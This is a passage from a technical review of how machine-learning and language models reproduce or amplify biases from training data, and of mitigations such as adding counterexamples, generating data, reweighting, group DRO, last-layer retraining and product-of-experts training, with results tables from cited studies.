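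Marin-Llobet and colleagues make a stronger argument from biases that the training data could not have contained. They cite an experiment in which models developed preferences among invented social groups, although the candidates from each group were equally good. A model that only reproduced the biases in its data could not do this. But the models in the experiment formed a new bias, perhaps from a few chance outcomes, rather than exaggerating an old one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also report that many biases have grown in newer models, but newer models usually have different training data too, so this trend cannot settle the dispute.

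Thaler and colleagues found that the share of women in each occupation in the training data correlated strongly with the share in the pre-trained OLMo's output, across different prompts and sampling settings. This shows that the model learned which occupations the data associate with women, but it does not rule out amplification, because a model can keep the occupations in the same order while moving all of them further from an even split.

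The evidence best fits the view that pre-trained models reproduce the bias in their training data and exaggerate it somewhat, by an amount that depends heavily on how it is measured. Neither reproduction nor exaggeration describes the models well after later training. The first OLMo went from under-representing women to over-representing them, and OLMo 3 moved further toward women although its fine-tuning data mostly associated the tested occupations with men. Marin-Llobet and colleagues are therefore probably right that cleaner data would not be enough, but the OLMo results support this because of these changes in later training, not because models amplify every bias they learn.

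They also warn that preference training can hide a bias without removing it. In research they cite, models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs. Someone who compared training stages using only direct questions would therefore see an improvement from preference training that does not appear in the dialect test.

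### When model output becomes training data

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which biased output influences people's decisions, the results enter the next model's training data, and the bias grows with each generation. They cite some evidence for the first step, but no experiment that follows the whole loop. In the hiring experiments they cite, people adopted a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Biderman and colleagues treat it as an open question whether training on model output compounds a bias or makes it harder to detect.

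A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose 60% of the engineers in human-written text are men, and every model adds 10 percentage points to the share in its training data. The first model's output then has 70% men. If a fraction f of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest is human-written text, the share of men in the training data settles at 60 + 10f/(1 − f) percent:

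| Share of training data from the previous model | Men in the training data | Men in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 75% | 90% | 100% |

When model output makes up a modest share of the training data, the bias grows a little and then stops, because the human-written text limits it. This assumes that people's own writing stays the same. If they adopt the model's bias, as in the hiring experiments, the 60% also rises and the bias can keep growing. Filtering or deliberately balancing model output would reduce the bias, so developers need to measure the bias in generated text before they add that text to a training set.

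## Adding counterexamples to the data

A model that learns quickly can pick up a bias from a few examples, but it can also learn from a few counterexamples. Suppose one rule uses the core feature and another uses the spurious feature, and each gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.9. Examples on which the rules agree don't change the odds between them, however many there are. A counterexample's label has probability 0.9 under the core rule and 0.1 under the spurious one, so it multiplies the odds of the core rule by 9. If a model starts with odds of 1:1000 on the core rule, it needs four counterexamples to favour that rule. If earlier training has raised the odds to 1:8, it needs only one.

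Neural networks need far more counterexamples than this, partly because they can memorise exceptions. But experiments with language models confirm that pre-training makes rare counterexamples more useful.

### What pre-trained models learn from rare exceptions

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on the 393,000 sentence pairs of MNLI and tested them on HANS, McCoy and colleagues' template test. Tu and colleagues counted 727 training pairs, about one in 540, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.

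| Model | Pre-training text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random starting weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS. Even the best model was far from solving the problem. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) reports that RoBERTa-large was right on 99.8% of the entailed pairs but only 56.5% of the non-entailed pairs.

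To find out where the improvement came from, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailed training pairs by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. Once they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance on HANS, like the model without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Pre-training therefore helped the models learn from exceptions in the data, but most still depended on those exceptions.

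The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs, most of which overlap only partly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the 727 full counterexamples contribute by themselves. Partial counterexamples probably help too.

### Why paraphrases gained little

Tu and colleagues also trained models to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training set, QQP, pairs that contain the same words nearly always have the same meaning. Only 247 of its 364,000 pairs are close counterexamples to this pattern. The test set, PAWS, includes pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

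Pre-training hardly helped on PAWS. BERT-base scored 36.1%, compared with 40.6% without pre-training, and the best model reached only 42.6%. One reason is that the PAWS counterexamples are harder to learn from than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models on 11,990 examples from each test, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have complicated grammar, while those in HANS average 9.2 words and come from a few templates. As the work on extractability suggests, the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard the core feature is to extract.

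### Longer fine-tuning and related tasks

Developers often stop fine-tuning after three or four passes through the data, when ordinary accuracy levels off. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base kept improving on HANS until about the tenth pass. Its training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A developer who uses ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop may therefore stop before the model has learned from the counterexamples.

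Training on related tasks at once can also help. Tu and colleagues trained a shared network on several inference and paraphrase datasets, with a separate output layer for each. This raised BERT-base from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. RoBERTa-base improved from 42.6% to 51.7% on PAWS but did not improve on HANS.

The other datasets might have supplied new counterexamples, or they might have helped the model learn from those already in the main dataset. To distinguish these explanations, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from one dataset at a time and tested BERT-base on PAWS:

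| Removed from training | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 228 random pairs from QQP, the main dataset | 44.3% |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2% |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI, a related dataset | 45.0% |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3% |

The results support the second explanation. They also show how much a few counterexamples can matter, since the 228 pairs make up only 0.06% of QQP.

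The benefit was narrow, however. HANS contains three kinds of misleading overlap, and 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are of one kind. On that kind, training on related tasks raised BERT-base's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.5%. On another, accuracy stayed at about 53%. A developer who adds counterexamples needs to cover the different ways the spurious feature can fail.

### Returning counterexamples in steps

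Reif and Schwartz measured how the benefit grows with the number of counterexamples. They grouped training examples by their representations inside a fine-tuned model and treated an example as a counterexample if its label differed from the most common one in its group. This method doesn't require anyone to name the bias, but it may also pick out examples that are simply difficult or mislabelled.

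Removing all of these examples from MNLI lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on similar test examples from 71.9% to 50.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test set by only about 2 points. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

They then put the counterexamples back in steps. Returning 20% closed about half of the gap, but returning 70% still did not restore the original accuracy. The pattern was similar in the other three datasets they tried. The first counterexamples returned are therefore the most valuable. Returning 20% still meant adding more than 16,000 pairs, because about 21% of MNLI counted as counterexamples under this definition.

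Reif and Schwartz conclude that better data alone will not solve the problem, because the model did poorly on these examples even after training on all of them.

### Five ways to change the balance

A developer can add new examples or make better use of existing ones:

| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect real examples | Which combination of feature and label is rare | Finding and labelling rare cases | The shortage isn't the cause of the bias |
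| Generate examples | How to change the label while keeping the spurious feature | Checking the results | Wrong labels, or signs that an example is artificial |
| Reweight or repeat examples | Which examples are counterexamples, or a substitute such as clusters | Some extra training | The model memorises the few examples |
| Subsample the majority | The group or class of each example | Discarded data | Lower accuracy, or the loss of another rare group |
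| Filter the data | Which examples only reinforce the bias | Scoring every example | The filter removes counterexamples |

### A current case: scoring English learners' answers

Wang and colleagues compared real, repeated and generated examples in a study of automated scoring. They used five questions from a California science test for 13- and 14-year-olds, with about 200,000 answers each. To imitate a small test, they trained BERT on 1% of the training data, which left roughly 5 to 25 top-scoring answers by English learners per question. These models widened the gap in top-score rates between fluent speakers and learners by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores.

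Wang and colleagues then added 20 top-scoring learner answers to each training set, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points:

| Question | None added | Real answers | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
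| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

Repeating or paraphrasing the few existing answers had little effect on average. To generate new ones, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o express the scientific content of a fluent speaker's top-scoring answer in the style of a learner's answer. A second model then discarded answers it classified as artificial. On question 3, amplification was 0.71 points without this filter and 0.31 with it. Overall scoring accuracy hardly changed.

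Generated answers gave better results on average than real ones, but the standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 1.3 points, so this ranking is uncertain. On question 4, even real answers did not help. The method also relies on content being separable from language, which may not be the case for tests that grade the writing itself.

The problem may be smaller with more data. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 21 questions from the same test and found no significant distortion of the gap in average scores when about 1,000 or 30,000 learner answers were available. The result for 1,000 is weak evidence because it rests on five questions, too few for their statistical test to reach the usual significance threshold. Average scores can also hide a problem that affects only top-scoring learners.

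For questions with only about 200 learner answers, training on equal numbers of learners and fluent speakers introduced a new distortion. The median gap between the groups was 0.49 points in the human scores and 0.47 for a model trained on the natural mix, but 0.37 for a model trained on the balanced data. If the human scores are right, the balanced model's smaller gap is an error rather than an improvement in fairness.

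A shortage of examples does not explain every gap. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned on 480 essays, including 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers. Despite the similar numbers, the model's scores for these two groups erred in opposite directions. Across 11 languages, the number of training essays did not correlate significantly with the error, although 11 languages are too few to rule out a correlation. Before paying for more data, a developer can add a small batch and check whether the gap changes.

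### Writing counterexamples with a language model

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automated the whole process for SNLI, an inference dataset of about 550,000 pairs. A model that saw only the hypotheses was right 61.6% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%, so the hypotheses clearly contained shortcuts. The procedure has four steps:

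1. Score each two-word phrase by ln(times it occurs with a label) × ln(P(label given phrase) ÷ P(label)). "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with "contradiction", so its score is about 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.2. "In the" is far more common but scores only about 2.4, because it says little about the label.
2. Take pairs with high-scoring phrases and have a language model change the premise so that the same hypothesis needs a different label.
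3. Keep a new pair only if two language models both accept it.
4. Train on the new pairs and their originals, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. Draw a new sample of ordinary examples for each pass.

Because the hypothesis stays the same, each phrase occurs equally often with two different labels in the paired examples. Clean examples without the phrase would not have this effect, and the experiments with poisoned data showed that such examples can even strengthen a pattern.

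| Training of a small language model | Ordinary accuracy | Both versions of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then new pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then new pairs and originals, mixed with ordinary data | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary data avoided most of the loss in accuracy. The gains levelled off at about 81% as the number of new pairs grew. The same procedure also produced the test pairs, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of counterexample. One of the two judges was the model that wrote the pairs, and it may have missed its own mistakes. A developer who uses this method needs an independent test in which people check some of the labels.

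### When generated data create a new shortcut

Generated examples can introduce a new spurious feature. Suppose most real photographs of landbirds have land in the background, and a developer adds generated images of landbirds on water. If the generator leaves traces in its images, a network can learn that water means "landbird" in generated images and "waterbird" in real ones. It then does well in training but still mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds in real photographs.

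Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that adding generated images to a biased dataset cannot remove every association between the label and the combination of background and source (real or generated). The real images keep their original bias even when the combined dataset is balanced. The association only causes harm if the network can tell real images from generated ones, which a developer can test by training a classifier to distinguish them.

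Qraitem and colleagues propose training first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real ones. On a dataset of faces with a 95% bias, this improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points compared with training on both together. The model can still learn the bias from the real images in the second stage, so they recommend adding a training method that counteracts bias. They generated their images with an early version of Stable Diffusion, and newer generators may leave fainter traces in their images.

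*SAGE* (2026) generates images without requiring group labels. It divides the training images into clusters, generates images for the sparse ones, and retrains the last layer on balanced data. It reports worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

### Reweighting and repeating

Reweighting makes each counterexample count for more, and repeating them has the same effect on average. If 100 of 10,000 examples are counterexamples, giving the two groups equal total weight makes each counterexample count as much as 99 ordinary examples. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that such large weights can make training unstable.

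Repeating counterexamples can also encourage memorisation. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) gave each class equal influence in training, a common substitute for balancing groups when the groups are unknown. On CelebA and a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, and ended up no better than without balancing. They believe the models overfitted the rarest group in the smaller class, such as blond men, because training repeated those examples so often.

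Tu and colleagues' finding that longer training helps may not conflict with this, because their models saw each counterexample only once per pass, with no extra weight. LaBonte and colleagues also trained about three times as long as usual on CelebA, and well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise found that reweighting by group works well if training stops at the right time. To find that time, a developer needs validation data with group labels, even if the training data have none.

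A milder version is to repeat examples only once. In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) trained a network briefly, split each class into two clusters by the network's outputs, duplicated the cluster with the higher loss, and restarted training. The method took 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute on their main datasets and improved performance on a balanced Waterbirds test by 5.8%. It needs no group labels, but it relies on the network learning the spurious feature first, which doesn't always happen.

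### Subsampling

Discarding majority examples avoids large weights. As described earlier, it worked well for large networks on CelebA, where reweighting failed. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large subsampled network had about the same average error there (11.1%) as a small reweighted one (11.3%), so the subsampled network did better on the worst group without losing average accuracy.

Balancing classes instead of groups can lower worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class. When LaBonte and colleagues cut the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds, they lost most of this group, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the rare group is in the smaller class, so the same procedure kept all of it and helped. As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding only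 part of the larger class and then sampling the classes equally. This did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and the online comments.

### Balanced datasets that still produce biased models

A balanced dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained one classifier to guess a person's gender from a photograph's labels and another to guess it from a model's outputs. They added random errors to the labels so that the labels were no more accurate than the model, then measured amplification as the difference between the two classifiers' accuracy. Unlike the directional measure, this one can detect a bias when the dataset is balanced.

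| Dataset | Images | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model | Amplification | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points | 58.2% |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 48.2% |
| imSitu (activities), original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points | 41.0% |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points | 34.6% |

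Balancing made gender harder to guess from the models' outputs, especially on COCO, but did not reduce amplification. It also removed 73% of the COCO images and lowered precision by 10 points.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* suggests that the remaining bias comes from unlabelled features, which nobody can balance without first labelling them. For example, cooking photographs may show equal numbers of men and women, but also many children. If children appear more often with women elsewhere in the data, a model that associates children with cooking will predict cooking too often for women.

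Part of the amplification may come from how it was measured. The classifiers received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but detailed numerical scores from the model, which can reveal gender even when the final predictions do not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's outputs can contain gender information even when its training data is balanced, but weaker evidence about how biased its decisions are.

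### Filtering

Filtering removes examples that a model can solve with the spurious feature, in the hope that the model will learn more from the rest. Filtering cannot add counterexamples that the data lacks. After removing the counterexamples from MNLI, Reif and Schwartz kept only the third of the remaining data on which a model's confidence varied most during training. Accuracy on the test counterexamples rose from 50.5% to only 51.4%, compared with 71.9% when the model trained on the full data.

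A filter designed for another purpose can also make a bias worse. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested dataset-shrinking methods on ten datasets with known spurious features. Many of these methods score each example by how difficult it is for a model. Counterexamples tend to be difficult, so a filter that keeps easy, typical examples can discard them. Scores based on an example's position among a pre-trained model's representations posed less risk, because on realistic data they hardly distinguished counterexamples from other examples.

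Keeping the difficult examples instead sometimes made the dataset less biased, but it did not reliably lead to good worst-group accuracy. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on small random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A developer who filters data for any reason should therefore compare worst-group accuracy before and after filtering.

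## Changing the training method

When a developer can't balance the data, or balancing doesn't remove the bias, they can instead change how the model learns or correct its predictions afterwards. The choice depends on whether the examples have group labels, whether anyone can identify the spurious feature, and whether the developer can retrain the model.

None of the studies below tested its method on a large language model. Three used BERT, and the others used image networks or smaller models. Their results suggest what to try on a current language model, but not how well it will work.

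### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on it. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

objective = the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ, where L_g is the average loss in group g

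Each group combines a label with a value of the spurious feature, such as "waterbird" with "land". Suppose one model has a loss of 0.9 on a group that makes up 1% of the data and 0.1 on every other group, while another model has a loss of 0.2 on every group. The first model has the lower average loss (0.108 versus 0.2), which is what ordinary training minimizes, but the second has the lower worst-group loss (0.2 versus 0.9), which is what group DRO minimizes.

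Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give this training procedure:

1. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(step size × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.
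5. Repeat from step 2.

The procedure increases the weight of groups with high losses, so the model learns more from them. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for new inputs.

The objective isn't enough by itself. A large network can memorise every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. The average and the worst-group objective then have the same solution, and the network may still fail on new members of the small group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularisation, which here means keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They did this either with strong weight decay or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data:

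| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

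On the image datasets, strong regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training leaves more errors in the small group, because errors there hardly raise the average loss. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The weight decay was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual setting, and it didn't help BERT on MNLI.

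Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by the developer. With C = 2, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, accuracy on the larger groups began to fall.

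A simpler alternative to group DRO is to weight each group by the inverse of its size. After tuning both methods, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO was somewhat better on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%), and much better on MNLI (77.7% against 64.8%). On MNLI, the fixed weights did worse than ordinary training, apparently because they overemphasised the rarest group. These weights depend only on a group's size, which doesn't show how hard the group is to learn, whereas group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

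Group DRO and reweighting also differ in theory. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, some choice of weights always gives the same model as group DRO. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example in which group DRO reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to 1.0.

Group DRO protects only the groups that the developer has defined. In the MNLI experiment, the groups depended on negation words such as "never", so nothing in the objective discouraged the model from relying on word overlap. Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments suggest that the method can still work when the groups are somewhat inaccurate.

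### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, but most of its benefit seems to come from the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a procedure called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out data with equal numbers from each group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
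3. Remove the network's last layer and record what the remaining layers compute for each held-out example.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from these values. Do this for ten random balanced subsets, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained with group DRO and early stopping had 90.6% before retraining and 90.0% after. Izmailov and colleagues compared several such methods on four image datasets and two text datasets. After every network's last layer was retrained, none of the methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points. They conclude that methods such as group DRO mainly improve how the network weights its features, and do little to improve the features themselves.

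This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model can represent the right feature without using it. It also helps developers, because fitting one layer takes little compute and only the balanced set needs group labels. For text, Izmailov and colleagues used BERT on MNLI and on online comments, where comments that mention a group such as Muslims or women are more likely to be labeled "toxic".

The choice of network and pre-training affected the features more than strong regularisation, which didn't improve them on most datasets. On natural images, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after the procedure. With a newer pre-trained image network, Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On satellite photographs from around the world, the same approach beat earlier results but reached only 50% in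 the worst region.

A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers compute, and those layers may still respond to the spurious feature. Salman and colleagues, for instance, found that their networks stayed partly sensitive to the yellow square unless fine-tuning could change every layer. A developer who sees this sensitivity remain has to retrain more of the network.

### Learning from a weak model's mistakes

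Without group labels, a developer can use a deliberately weak model to find the examples that contradict a shortcut. A model with little capacity tends to learn the easiest patterns, so its confident mistakes are often counterexamples. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, use these mistakes as follows:

1. Train a weak model on the full training set. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, and their main model was a version of BERT with 110 million.
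2. Freeze the weak model.
3. Train the main model so that the product of the two models' predictions fits the labels.
4. Discard the weak model and use the main model alone.

The combination is called a product of experts:

combined probability of a label ∝ weak model's probability × main model's probability

The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose an inference pair has high word overlap and the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives each of two labels 0.5, so the combined probability of entailment is 0.9. As in the account of gradient starvation, an example's influence on training is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The pair's influence is therefore 0.1 if the correct label is entailment and 0.9 if it isn't. In ordinary training, it would start at 0.5 in both cases.

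Counterexamples keep influencing the main model even after it gets them right. To raise the combined probability of the correct label to 0.9 on such a pair, the main model has to give that label odds of 81 to 1. When the weak model gives every label the same probability, the main model learns as it would in ordinary training.

Sanh and colleagues trained the models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, McCoy and colleagues' template sentences:

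| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The product of experts raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs by 30 points but lowered it on the entailed pairs by 17, so average accuracy on HANS rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. Much of the change came from the model answering "not entailed" more often, and a smaller part came from it telling the two kinds of pairs apart better. Adding the ordinary loss gave almost the same average, 67.9%, and lowered the other scores less. Results on HANS also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points for the pure product of experts.

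The weak model can help a developer find biases as well as correct them. Sanh and colleagues read 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had confidently misclassified. In 43% of them, it predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it predicted "entailment" for a pair with high word overlap. Both were known shortcuts in MNLI. They also noticed a less familiar shortcut, which linked negative words such as "dull" and "boring" to contradiction.

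A model can also be weak because it was trained on little data. Sanh and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Utama and colleagues, whose weak model was a full-sized BERT trained on 2,000 examples. The resulting main model scored 86.1% on the entailed pairs and 55.2% on the non-entailed ones. An earlier method by Clark and colleagues, which requires someone to specify the bias, scored 71.2% on the non-entailed pairs but only 64.7% on the entailed ones.

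The method needs counterexamples. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues put a marker at the start of each hypothesis, and the marker indicated the correct label in a set share of the training examples. When that share was 60% or more, the product of experts lost less accuracy than ordinary training. As the share approached 100%, the weak model made too few mistakes and the advantage shrank. The method might also go wrong if the weak model learns the core feature along with the spurious one, or if many of its "mistakes" are really wrong labels.

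### Raising the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that large learning rates make networks rely less on spurious features and make them easier to compress, so a developer can remove more of their units without losing much accuracy.

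Barsbey and colleagues tested this on artificial data, on altered images such as coloured digits, and on CelebA and Waterbirds. Counterexamples made up 2.5% or 10% of the training examples in the artificial data and altered images. They link the effect to counterexamples that the network gets confidently wrong. This is plausible, because such examples influence training the most, and a large learning rate increases the change they cause. The finding also fits an observation by Hall and colleagues, whose networks amplified bias slightly more each time the training schedule reduced the learning rate.

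A developer has to choose a learning rate anyway, so trying a few larger ones takes little extra work and requires no group labels. But Barsbey and colleagues mostly study tasks where the core feature always gives the right label and the spurious one sometimes fails. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about cases where the core feature is noisy, as it often is in data about people. They also used images and strings of bits, not language, so the best learning rate for fine-tuning a pre-trained language model would need to be tested separately.

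### Suppressing rare patterns that nobody has identified

The methods so far need counterexamples, and most also need group labels. Both may be missing if only three training images have a yellow square and all three show the same class. The earlier formula for such patterns depends on s, the squared strength of the pattern divided by the variance of the noise around it. Adding random noise to the inputs lowers s by raising that variance. In the linear analysis by Yang and colleagues, weight decay lowers s in the same way.

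Take the earlier case of a strong pattern (s = 10,000) in a class of 6,000 examples, and add enough noise to make s a hundred times smaller:

| Marked examples | Effect without added noise | Effect with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% of K | 2.4% of K |
| 30 | 96% of K | 20% of K |
| 300 | nearly 100% of K | 71% of K |

The remedy therefore works best when the pattern is rarest. But both noise and weight decay make the core feature less useful to the model, which raises K, the largest effect the pattern can have. Noise generally lowered accuracy in the linear analysis, while weight decay could improve it under some conditions.

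Both remedies lowered the spurious score in Yang and colleagues' image networks but did not eliminate it. At a well-chosen strength, they also raised accuracy on marked images without much loss on ordinary images. On simple images, convolutional networks were slightly less affected than plain multilayer networks.

Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, didn't help. The spurious scores were usually about the same with and without it, and stronger clipping reduced the effect but also lowered accuracy.

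Deleting the marked images after training didn't help either. Yang and colleagues tried two methods meant to imitate a network trained without certain examples. One continued training for another 70 passes on the remaining data, as many as in the original training. The other estimated how the deleted examples had changed the weights and reversed that change. Neither changed the spurious score much. Salman and colleagues' linear account of why biases survive fine-tuning may explain why the first method failed. A developer who finds harmful examples after training may therefore have to retrain from scratch, or add examples that show the pattern with other labels.

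Weight decay can also suppress what a model learns from rare counterexamples. In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, strong weight decay with ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Differential privacy involves the same trade-off. It adds noise during training so that data from any one person or small group can't change the model much. This provably defends against rare patterns, but it would equally limit the influence of a few helpful examples. Yang and colleagues also warn that it may greatly reduce accuracy.

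### Removing features from a trained model

A developer who can't retrain a model may still be able to change its last layer. Leino and colleagues, who traced some over-prediction to too much weight on weak features, remove those features as follows:

1. Measure each feature's influence, which is the average change in the model's output when the feature increases slightly. In a deep network, the features are the inputs to the last layer.
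2. Keep the α features with the most positive influence and the β features with the most negative influence, and set the weights of all the others to zero.
3. Try different values of α and β. Among the versions that are at least as accurate on the training data as the original model, choose the one with the least over-prediction.

Some version always passes the test in step 3, because the search includes keeping every feature. The table shows how far the models over-predicted one class, in percentage points, and how accurate they were:

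| Data | Over-prediction before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (attractive or not) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Photographs of birds and frogs | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Smokers dataset | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Glioma dataset | 17.4 | 12.2 | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Colon dataset | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Artificial data with 1,000 weak features | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

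On CelebA, the method removed more than 95% of the over-prediction without lowering accuracy. It had almost no effect on the colon data or the artificial data, even though the artificial data were designed to have too many weak features. On the artificial data, a penalty that sets many weights to zero reduced over-prediction further, to 5.7 points, but also lowered accuracy to 71.4%. On the colon data, the same penalty raised over-prediction to 35.5 points.

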